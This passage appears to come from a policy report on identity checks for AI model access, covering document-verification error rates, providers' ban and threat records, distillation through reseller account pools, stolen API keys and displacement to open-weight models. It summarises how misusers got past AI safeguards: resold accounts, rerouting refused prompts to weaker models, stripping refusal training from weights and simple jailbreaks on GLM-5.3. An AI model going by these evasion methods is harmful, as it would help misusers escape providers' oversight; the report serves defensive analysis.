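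Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) reports a sample of more than 2,000 documents from 24 states, though Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. Error rates for foreign passports could be quite different. The fakes came through a government forensic laboratory, and an amateur's forgery might be easier to spot. Because DHS kept the makers of the systems it tested anonymous, the results don't show how well Anthropic's contractor, Persona, performs.

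### Documents made with AI

Image generators could make forgery cheaper, although researchers disagree about how much they already have. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a review of the field, lists cases in which AI-generated documents passed automated checks, and the case of a seller who pleaded guilty after supplying more than 10,000 AI-generated documents worldwide. It also cites a 2025 survey of organisations in India, 69 per cent of which thought their own systems were inadequate against such documents.

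Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, is less alarmed. He tried several publicly available image models and examined their output as a forensic specialist would. The images looked right on the surface but didn't reproduce the physical traces of real printing, materials and security features. He also suspects that two well-known underground sellers rely mostly on templates and ordinary image editing, with AI in a minor role. The study was small and qualitative, and it reported no error rates.

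Both accounts may be right, because a remote check uses only a photograph. An expert holding the card can examine ink and plastic that a phone camera hardly records. People have reportedly used documents from one of those sellers to pass checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and payment companies, despite flaws that Vinogradov thinks an expert would notice. Checks that do well in a laboratory may also do worse in real use. NIST's *GenAI*, a page about an evaluation of deepfake detectors, reports that performance drops by 45 to 50 per cent between academic tests and real use, though that figure covers detectors of AI-made media in general, not document checks.

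### Stolen documents and live faces

Software is much better at comparing faces than at inspecting documents. DHS had 1,632 volunteers test 16 systems that compare a selfie with the portrait on a document, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten of the 16 met every minimum standard, and five met all the stricter goals. Three systems failed to recognise the document's rightful owner more than half the time.

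False match rates are usually measured by comparing people at random. This understates the risk, because a thief can look for a document whose owner resembles him. When DHS compared demographically similar people, the median system's false match rate was 11 times as high, and only 7 of the 16 systems kept it to an acceptable level (Biometric Update, *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*). The rate could still be very low. Shufti, one of the better vendors, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 0.02 per cent.

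An impostor may instead show the camera a picture or a mask of the document's owner. Liveness detection is meant to prevent this by checking that a real person is present. Active systems require the user to do something, such as turn their head, whereas passive ones only analyse the image. DHS tested six active and 12 passive systems. Only one passive system met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. It missed 1.7 per cent of them and refused fewer than 0.5 per cent of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. One active system stopped every attack but refused about 6 per cent of genuine users.

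A strong face check doesn't make up for a weak document check. A forger can put his own photo on a fake card, and his selfie will match it. Only the document check can detect the forgery, and DHS found that check to be the least reliable part of the process.

Honest users, by contrast, have to pass every stage, so the errors add up. If failures at each stage are unrelated, up to about 3.7 per cent of honest applicants would fail on their first attempt, given the error rates of the best document check, the best reported face comparison (under 0.08 per cent) and the best passive liveness test.

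### A million applicants

Suppose a provider requires identification from a million applicants, of whom 1,000 intend to misuse the model. The request deters 500 of them. Another 300 submit false papers, and the check catches 90 per cent of them, so 30 get in. The last 200 use real people's identities, with the owners' help or through accounts already verified, and all of them get in. The provider therefore admits 230 misusers instead of 1,000. If the check also wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the 999,000 honest applicants, it turns away 9,990 people.

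So more than 97 per cent of the people the check refuses are honest. If a provider reported every failed verification as an attacker stopped, it would greatly overstate how many attackers it had stopped.

The table repeats the calculation with error rates from two of the systems in the DHS test.

| Document check | Fakes accepted | Honest applicants refused | Misusers admitted | Honest people turned away |
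|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 1% | 230 | 9,990 |
| Microblink's system | 0.88% | 3.15% | 203 | about 31,500 |
| System with the fewest wrongful refusals | 13.8% | 0.6% | 241 | about 6,000 |

Microblink's system keeps out about 39 more misusers than the most lenient system, but it also makes some 25,500 more wrongful refusals, or over 600 for each additional misuser kept out. That might be worthwhile for a model that could help with a major attack, but hardly for one that drafts emails.

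Even a perfect document check would admit 200 misusers, so the number admitted depends mostly on how many misusers give up and how many can borrow a real name. None of the tests in this section measured either number. If only 100 gave up and the other 900 split between false papers and real identities in the same proportions as before, 414 would get in. Those who get in are also unlikely to be typical, because a curious novice is more likely to give up than a gang that buys identities in bulk.

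Allowing retries also changes the results. According to Forrester, Anthropic lets users try again after a blurry photograph, an unreadable or expired document or a technical fault, and those who run out of attempts can contact the company through a form. This helps many honest applicants pass. But a forger with a 10 per cent chance of success on each try would have a 27 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries, which is a reason to limit attempts, as OpenAI does.

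### Honest users who are turned away

Some users are wrongly refused more often than others. In the earlier DHS round, which included 660 people in its liveness tests, active systems failed to accept 9 per cent of users aged 18 to 45 and 20 per cent of those aged 46 and over. Error rates also varied significantly between phone models.

Other people have no document that the service accepts. Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, began accepting passport cards as well as passport books in 2026, partly because some people have the card but not the book, according to its notice to partner agencies, *New ID type* (2026). People who carry only a digital driving licence can't verify with OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither company has published how many people fail for lack of an accepted document.

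In October 2026, people with Russian passports complained that Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts after they verified their identity. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), drawing on a report by the news site Meduza, described a paying subscriber living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. Anthropic supports Claude there, but the user reported losing access immediately after submitting a Russian passport. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences.

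The cause of the suspensions is unconfirmed. One user shared a message, supposedly from Anthropic but not independently authenticated, that cited "a large number of signals" of breaches of its usage policy and said staff had reviewed them. Anthropic's published rules don't list Russian citizenship as a ground for suspension. The company had not publicly answered the complaints when Tech Times UK reported them on 30 October. Users who think Anthropic disabled their account by mistake can appeal.

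If the company excluded the passport's owner because of nationality, the identity check had read the passport correctly, and error rates like those from DHS would not include the case. The complaints could also discourage other Russians abroad from verifying, whatever they wanted the model for, and a provider might mistake their absence for deterrence of misuse.

### Leaked identity documents

Every identity check also creates a collection of documents worth stealing. The data theft at South Korea's Nate and Cyworld was an early example. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that attackers had compromised a customer support contractor and may have gained access to photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The users had submitted the photographs to appeal decisions about their age.

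Anthropic leaves the images with Persona and says it uses them only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, not to train models. Keeping them in one place reduces the number of copies, but they could still be exposed, as Discord users' documents were through a contractor. People can't change their face or date of birth after a breach, as they could a stolen password.

Leaks can also weaken identity checks at other services. Someone who obtains a photograph of a real passport can copy accurate details into a forgery and imitate the portrait in front of a camera. As more services collect documents, the supply of stolen identities may grow. A user who refuses to upload a passport to a chatbot may therefore be acting out of caution.

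## What AI providers' records show about misuse and verified accounts

AI companies publish counts of the accounts they ban and detailed descriptions of a few investigations. These records show how misusers get access, what exposes them and what they do after a ban, but can't measure deterrence directly.

### Eleven million banned accounts

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Identity checks on Claude began in April 2026, but the increase is weak evidence of their effect because the total counts accounts rather than people, and a single reseller can run more than 20,000 accounts.

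The total may also cover more than it used to. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) described its bans as enforcement of its usage policy, which forbids things like fraud and hacking. The 2026 page adds the terms of service and the rule against using Claude from unsupported countries, so the 11.4 million could include someone who opened an account in China to practise English. Anthropic doesn't say how many bans followed a failed identity check. According to ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*, it also had not said what share of users would face a check.

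In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11 per 100 appeals. In the second half of 2024, it overturned about 4 per 100 (Anthropic, 2025). The rate could have risen because the company now bans more people by mistake, or because the company now catches more mistakes on appeal, since some flagged users can now prove who they are.

Serious cases make up a tiny part of these totals. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. In the second half of 2025 alone, it banned about 1,700 times as many accounts for all reasons combined.

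### Who the companies catch

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes investigations from December 2025 to August 2026. The investigations covered a hacking team that Anthropic links to Russian espionage, suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters, Chinese police units, a weapons workshop in Yemen and a studio that filled dating apps with AI-run profiles, among others. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and warns that they aren't typical.

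Curious novices hardly appear in AI providers' records. The closest examples are two computing students in Changsha, but Anthropic says they were part of a sustained espionage operation. One was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Someone seeking that kind of work may have little to fear from an American company learning their name.

OpenAI's public cases also tend to involve organised groups. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers, hackers and covert propaganda operations. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia.

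Some people who misuse AI models simply open an account. One subscriber in Mali, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Others spread their work over several accounts or hide their location. Anthropic doesn't serve Iran, but Iranian propaganda officials registered with foreign phone numbers and used VPNs, which make internet traffic appear to come from somewhere else.

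Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public information as ways the company finds misusers. OpenAI began one investigation of Cambodian scammers after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The table gives four of Anthropic's cases.

| Case | Access to Claude | What gave the user away | After the ban |
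|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | One account | A tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group | Anthropic built automated detection for similar operations |
| Political posts in Kenya | One account | A tip from OpenAI | Anthropic built detection for the same behaviour |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | 29 accounts in rotation | Anthropic's own investigation | Anthropic expected the operator to open new accounts |
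| Platform for virus researchers | Resellers and fake accounts | A biology filter blocked a grant application | The operator was back within days |

Anthropic does not say that an identity document exposed the user in any of its cases. Users often identified themselves. The Iranian officials hid their location when they registered, then told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. A user in China mentioned being an information security officer for the state. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to polish work reports, which revealed how the users were trying to avoid detection.

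These people seem to have worried more about being blocked by Anthropic than about being identified. If so, a passport check would have worked mainly by keeping them out. An Iranian official could not have registered without someone else's papers, but the prospect of being named might not have bothered him.

### Coming back after a ban

Anthropic's most detailed account of a return concerns the virus researchers' platform. In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The request came through the platform, which served dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutes, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service under which Anthropic keeps no record of what users write.

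Anthropic banned the accounts it could find and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform using ordinary consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. The scientists continued to reach Claude through partners whose requests Anthropic doesn't retain, and the platform sent more permissive models the prompts that Claude would refuse.

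A passport check on every new subscription would have made this return harder. But Anthropic mainly checks users it has flagged, so someone with a new identity can use the service for a while before any check.

People also return to a company after it bans them, and use other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that came back to ChatGPT and wrote prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. The Kenyan case began when OpenAI told Anthropic about somebody who had returned to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says more generally that misusers may use different models at different stages of their work. A ban tied to a passport would carry over to another provider only if the companies shared their ban lists.

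Anthropic doesn't report what share of banned users return, and it would struggle to work this out. Banned users who return undetected look like new customers, so Anthropic can count only the ones it catches.

Some bans come too late to have much effect. The Malian surveillance system, which covers about 25 million SIM cards, runs on local computers with its own AI models, so banning the consultant stopped further design work with Claude but did not shut down the system.

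### Three laboratories and 24,000 accounts

The largest abuse in these records, by number of requests, is copying through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese laboratories distilled Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.

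Much of the evidence was metadata, which is information about a request other than its content, such as the internet address it came from. Anthropic says it identified each laboratory with high confidence, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same behaviour.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic says it made the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; metadata led to particular researchers |
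| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Metadata and shared infrastructure; the timing fitted its published product plans |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

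The laboratories reached Claude through resellers with large pools of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, spread across Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms. It mixed the requests used to copy Claude with those of unrelated customers, and it replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. A single request could look harmless, and the pattern appeared only when hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt.

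The people behind the fraudulent accounts most often exploited Anthropic's arrangements for education, security research and start-ups. Anthropic tightened verification for all three in response. This is some of the clearest evidence in the company's records that weak identity checks attract abuse, though Anthropic didn't say how much the stricter checks helped.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Babu in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic can count the requests it receives, but it has to infer which laboratory sent them. It described its evidence without publishing the underlying records. It also competes with the three companies, and it used the same announcement to argue for restricting their access to advanced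 chips.

### What happened after Anthropic named them

Public exposure doesn't seem to have deterred the laboratories. In September Anthropic attributed over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July 2026 to DeepSeek, about 80 times the total it had reported for that laboratory in February. It attributed over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. It also said MiniMax had used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but all three laboratories were still collecting Claude's answers after Anthropic had named them.

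One reason may be that being named had few consequences. Existing US export controls don't cover this kind of copying, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. A ban also has little effect on a laboratory that can buy access from another reseller.

Anthropic's numbers for the Chinese company Alibaba show how uncertain such counts can be. Anthropic told US senators and officials in a letter that operators linked to Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. The September report gives over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Growth in July can't explain the gap, because even at the reported peak of nearly 3 million a day, July could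 account for at most 93 million. That leaves at least 58 million for May and June, about twice the letter's total for April to June. Anthropic may have linked more accounts to Alibaba after sending the letter, or counted differently, but it doesn't explain the change.

Anthropic says Alibaba responded to bans on one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts by shifting its traffic to another pool. Safeguards in the model itself had more effect on Zhipu, another Chinese developer, which gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, both of which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

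### How resale hides the user

An identity check identifies only the account holder. When a reseller passes on a customer's request, the provider sees the reseller's payment card and internet address. If it asks for a passport, it sees the passport of whoever opened the account. Because many customers share the account, the provider may mistake their activity for that of one heavy user with unusual interests, even after reviewing it carefully.

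Anthropic found one account with resold access that sent tens of thousands of messages within days on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, one customer used it to draft an entire grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. The proposed work involved weakening a virus, so Anthropic's filters allowed the request. Judging a borderline request like this one depends heavily on knowing who is asking, and resale hides that information.

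Some users don't know which model they are using. Anthropic says that over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera data to find out whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. No warning from Anthropic could have deterred this customer, who thought the request was going to a Chinese company.

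### Paying for one model and getting another

Buying from a reseller is also less reliable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers that offer models in restricted regions and don't disclose how they obtain them. They searched the published code of research papers for the resellers' web addresses. By December 2025, they had found 17 services in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by conferences and journals. So the customers include many ordinary researchers, often at institutions in places such as China, where they can't buy access directly.

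The sellers are hard to identify too. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing.

The researchers tested eight models at each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints (the addresses where programs send requests for a particular model). They used a fingerprinting program to send each endpoint a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with those of known models. At 11 endpoints (46 per cent), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version. At two of the services, the model advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model.

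Zhang and colleagues checked the fingerprinting program on endpoints they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged 3 per cent of endpoints that served the advertised model and missed 5 per cent of substitutions, so test errors alone are unlikely to explain the 11 failures. But four of the failures don't look like attempts to cheat customers, because the answers matched a newer or larger model from the same company, which would be unlikely to save money. The results also cover only three of the 17 services.

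An endpoint that passed the fingerprint check could still give poor answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, but it scored about 37 per cent on medical exam questions through them, compared with about 84 per cent through Google. The cause is unknown.

This lowers the expected benefit of misuse for a fraudster who uses a reseller to avoid showing a passport. Using a reseller also carries other risks. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers offered cheap access to Claude, but secretly supplied a different model and installed software that stole customers' Claude logins. Some resellers save their customers' conversations, which may include a record of the misuse, and sell them. The Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts for training.

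These drawbacks probably affect small buyers most. A laboratory that buys millions of answers can test them, and the copying campaigns evidently got access to the real Claude.

### Misuse on honest customers' accounts

A thief can use a customer's account directly instead of going through a reseller. Programs usually access a hosted model with an API key, a secret string that works like a password. Developers sometimes leave these keys in phone apps or published code by mistake. One operator whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and other secrets.

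ShinyHunters members also found their victims' AI keys during break-ins, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' requests.

Verifying the identity of a stolen API key's owner doesn't help identify the thief, and may at first direct suspicion at the victim. A hardware key, which OpenAI requires for trusted cyber access, protects a person's sign-in but would not by itself protect an API key left in an app.

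A Russian-speaking extortionist attacked identity checks directly, building bots that opened accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces and passed automated identity verification. The extortionist also lured people to copies of real verification pages. Victims showed their documents and completed the genuine check, while the extortionist captured the documents and the verified session. Anthropic doesn't report anyone using these methods against Claude's own checks.

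The extortionist also wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. After tricking an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys, the extortionist used similar methods to attack about 30 AI companies in four days. None of the attempts to reach the unreleased model worked.

To deter such theft, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in December 2024. According to Microsoft, the group used customers' exposed keys to enter its hosted OpenAI service, bypassed the safeguards and resold access to people who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. After the court papers became public, some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. Exposure clearly worried them, but it came after they had committed the acts.

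### When the provider already knows the user

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models, which are restricted to vetted members of a trusted-access programme, but it also found none on the public Fable model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were available for less than three months of the period that Anthropic examined. The clean record on Mythos could be due to vetting, the small number of users or the short time.

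An accident at Anthropic provides a larger sample of vetted users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that about 50,000 contractors used Claude from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters that block help with biological weapons. They rated and tested the model for outside vendors, which had vetted them. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the recording of flagged messages.

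Anthropic later had another Claude model search all 133 million exchanges. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from exercises that tested Claude with harmful requests. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen test conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations contained information that could have both peaceful and harmful uses.

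This is encouraging, but the group was too small to reveal very rare misuse. If 6 in every 100,000 contractors had sought help with a weapon, the 50,000 would have included about three on average, with a 5 per cent chance of none. Even a perfect search that found nobody couldn't rule out a slightly lower rate. The result also doesn't prove that vetting works. Anthropic admitted that someone planning harm could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and many of the contractors' conversations were short.

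A few contractors misused their access to AI models even though their employers knew who they were and they had jobs to lose. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that they had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and use models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, they could use one of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, without the biology filters. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had taken the model's weights or customers' data.

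Anthropic's records support verification more as a way to judge who should get access than as a deterrent. In two cases, researchers used Claude to design or modify toxins, and the biology filters let most of the work through because it could also lead to medicines. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably detect intent in such work, and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users. Knowing an applicant's institution won't reveal intent either, but it gives the provider more evidence than the wording of a request does. However, a state laboratory with harmful aims may have an excellent scientific reputation and so pass vetting.

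### Why verified users could look worse

Anthropic's ban counts and threat report don't give separate misuse rates for verified and unverified users. Even if a provider published both rates, comparing them could be badly misleading, because users aren't assigned to the two groups at random.

Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million users misuse its models. The provider flags 2,000 accounts and asks their owners for identification. Of the 500 misusers in this group, 400 refuse and lose access, and 100 pass with borrowed names. Of the 1,500 honest users, 1,400 pass and 100 refuse.

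| Group | Users | Misusers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified after a flag | 1,500 | 100 | 6.7% |
| Never asked | 998,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

The check removed 400 of the 1,000 misusers, but the misuse rate is more than 130 times as high among verified users. A critic could use these figures to argue that verification attracts criminals.

In a trusted-access programme, the bias could go the other way. Security professionals apply because they need the model for work, and most would never have misused it. If they misuse it less than the public does, the programme may have selected honest people rather than deterred misuse. But their normal work can look suspicious, and a programme that keeps members' data to look for violations will also catch misuse that would go unnoticed on an ordinary account.

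Comparing the same accounts before and after a check can also overstate the check's effect, because providers tend to flag people when their behaviour is at its worst. Someone who sent 20 suspicious requests in one week may send only two the next, even if nobody asks for identification.

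## Whether misusers move to open-weight models

A misuser who refuses to show a passport can download an open-weight model instead. An identity check reduces misuse only if misusers give up or do less harm with the alternative.

### How often crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists have mostly studied the displacement of crime from one place to another, after measures such as extra patrols, better locks or street cameras. They compare crime in the protected area with crime in the surrounding streets and in similar places further away. Suppose patrols cut burglaries in one district from 100 to 60, while burglaries in the surrounding streets rise from 50 to 60. If nothing else changed, the district's drop of 40 includes 10 burglaries that moved to the surrounding streets and 30 that the patrols prevented.

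The most cited figures on displacement come from Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier, which contained 574 observations of side effects. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the observations. In 27 per cent, crime also fell outside the protected area, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. In the 13 evaluations that allowed an overall tally, less crime was usually displaced than prevented.

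The 26 per cent is the share of results that two reviewers judged "consistent with" displacement, not the share of crime that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat the figures as a general guide, in *About the Data Presented in Table 1*. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes that few evaluations focus on such side effects.

Later reviews of policing were at least as encouraging. In *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (2011), Bowers, Johnson and colleagues found no significant average change in crime near the targeted places, though the trend was towards a fall. Campbell's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024) covers 65 studies of policing at the places with the most crime. It concludes that benefits are more likely to spread to neighbouring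 areas than crime is to move there.

One explanation is that offenders don't know exactly where a police operation ends, so they are careful nearby too. Moving also takes effort, since a burglar on unfamiliar streets has to learn which houses are empty and how to get away.

Neither reason applies well to AI models. Users learn about an identity check as soon as a service asks for a document, and they may be able to switch to another model within minutes. The averages from policing therefore probably underestimate displacement between AI models, and the spammers who switched from .cn to .ru domains may be a better guide. Displacement is also harder to measure here, because nobody counts the requests people send to models on their own computers the way criminologists can count burglaries in the next street.

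### Age checks on pornographic websites

Age-verification laws show how people respond when one website restricts access and a similar one doesn't. Since January 2023, laws in 25 American states have required pornographic websites to verify that visitors are adults, often with a government document or a credit card. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked everyone in almost all of these states instead of checking visitors' ages. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

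*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in states that had passed age-verification laws with an estimate, based on data from other states, of what people would have searched for without the laws. After three months, searches for the main site that obeyed the laws were 51 per cent lower than expected. Searches for the main site that didn't were 48.1 per cent higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6 per cent higher. These percentages can't be added up, because each is relative to a different number of searches. Google also locates users by internet address, so people already using a VPN seemed to be somewhere else.

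*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoids both problems by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 Americans. Software on the panel members' devices recorded the visits, so a VPN did not hide them. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Of the other 50, about 30 continued on the restricted sites, mainly through VPNs, 10 moved to unrestricted sites, and 10 stopped.

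Of the time people had spent on the restricted sites alone, 59 per cent continued, 21 per cent moved to other sites and 21 per cent stopped. Time on Pornhub fell by 54 per cent, but total time on adult sites fell by only 8 per cent. Pornhub's own records would have shown only the larger fall, which would have made them as misleading as the Chinese domain registry's.

Unlike AI misusers, these people were adults doing something lawful, with little reason to fear punishment. Pornhub turned everyone away, so the figures don't show how many people would have left rather than show a document. The VPNs worked because the blocks applied only in certain states. If an AI provider checked its users everywhere, a VPN wouldn't help, and some people who would otherwise have used one would presumably switch to another service. The 21 per cent that moved may therefore understate how much switching a check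 on an AI model would cause.

Young adults are the closest match to curious novices. Brown and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 24 reduced their total time on adult sites less than people aged 25 to 44 did, apparently because they used VPNs more.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

The best open-weight models are still weaker than the best hosted ones, so they are not as close a substitute as one pornographic website is for another. Researchers usually measure the gap as the number of months since hosted models first performed as well as the best open-weight model does now. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in general ability from January to May 2026. That was 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

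In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. The best was GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (Z.ai) released in June 2026. It matched hosted models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and one from almost seven months earlier on the networks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open-weight and hosted models.

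The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model's hacking ability to that of a hosted model released in February, and its general ability to that of one released the previous December. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months from 291 hacking tasks, according to the news site The Decoder.

The newest estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August. It uses a version of Epoch AI's index designed for hacking. When Epoch AI introduced that index in June, it combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well a model builds exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws).

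| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best at each date since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models as a group | Hacking | 5.7 months |
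| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The groups used different tests, so the table doesn't show whether the gap grew between July and October. A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when hosted models are improving quickly. In July the two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In tests on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

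GLM-5.3 closed some of that gap within weeks. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

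The evidence on biology is older and doesn't give a lag in months. In August 2025, OpenAI retrained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* found that even this version did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company did not rate as a high biological risk. OpenAI had an interest in the result because it was deciding whether to release gpt-oss. Open-weight models have also improved a great deal since then. CAISI's more recent test found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. But CAISI didn't score the answers for accuracy, so the test doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 is better at biology.

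### Safeguards on a downloaded model

People who download a model can run it without the provider's filters, monitoring or bans. The downloaded copy is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. They can then pass the altered copy to others. No provider sees what anyone does with a private copy, so investigators have no access log to consult.

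A novice who downloads a model and doesn't alter it may still meet some refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI sent it, but none of ten technical tasks that involved building exploits with no stated criminal purpose. The safeguards on the newer GLM-5.3 seem weaker. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai.

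The gap in months may also overstate what a misuser loses by leaving a hosted model. AISI and CAISI switched off the hosted models' outer safeguards, such as filters on requests, to measure the models' full ability. The public gets these models with the filters on. Someone who wants to build an exploit may already find an unfiltered open-weight model more useful than the public version of a stronger hosted one, whether or not the provider checks identity. Identity checks therefore matter most in trusted-access programmes, which relax those filters.

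### What offenders choose

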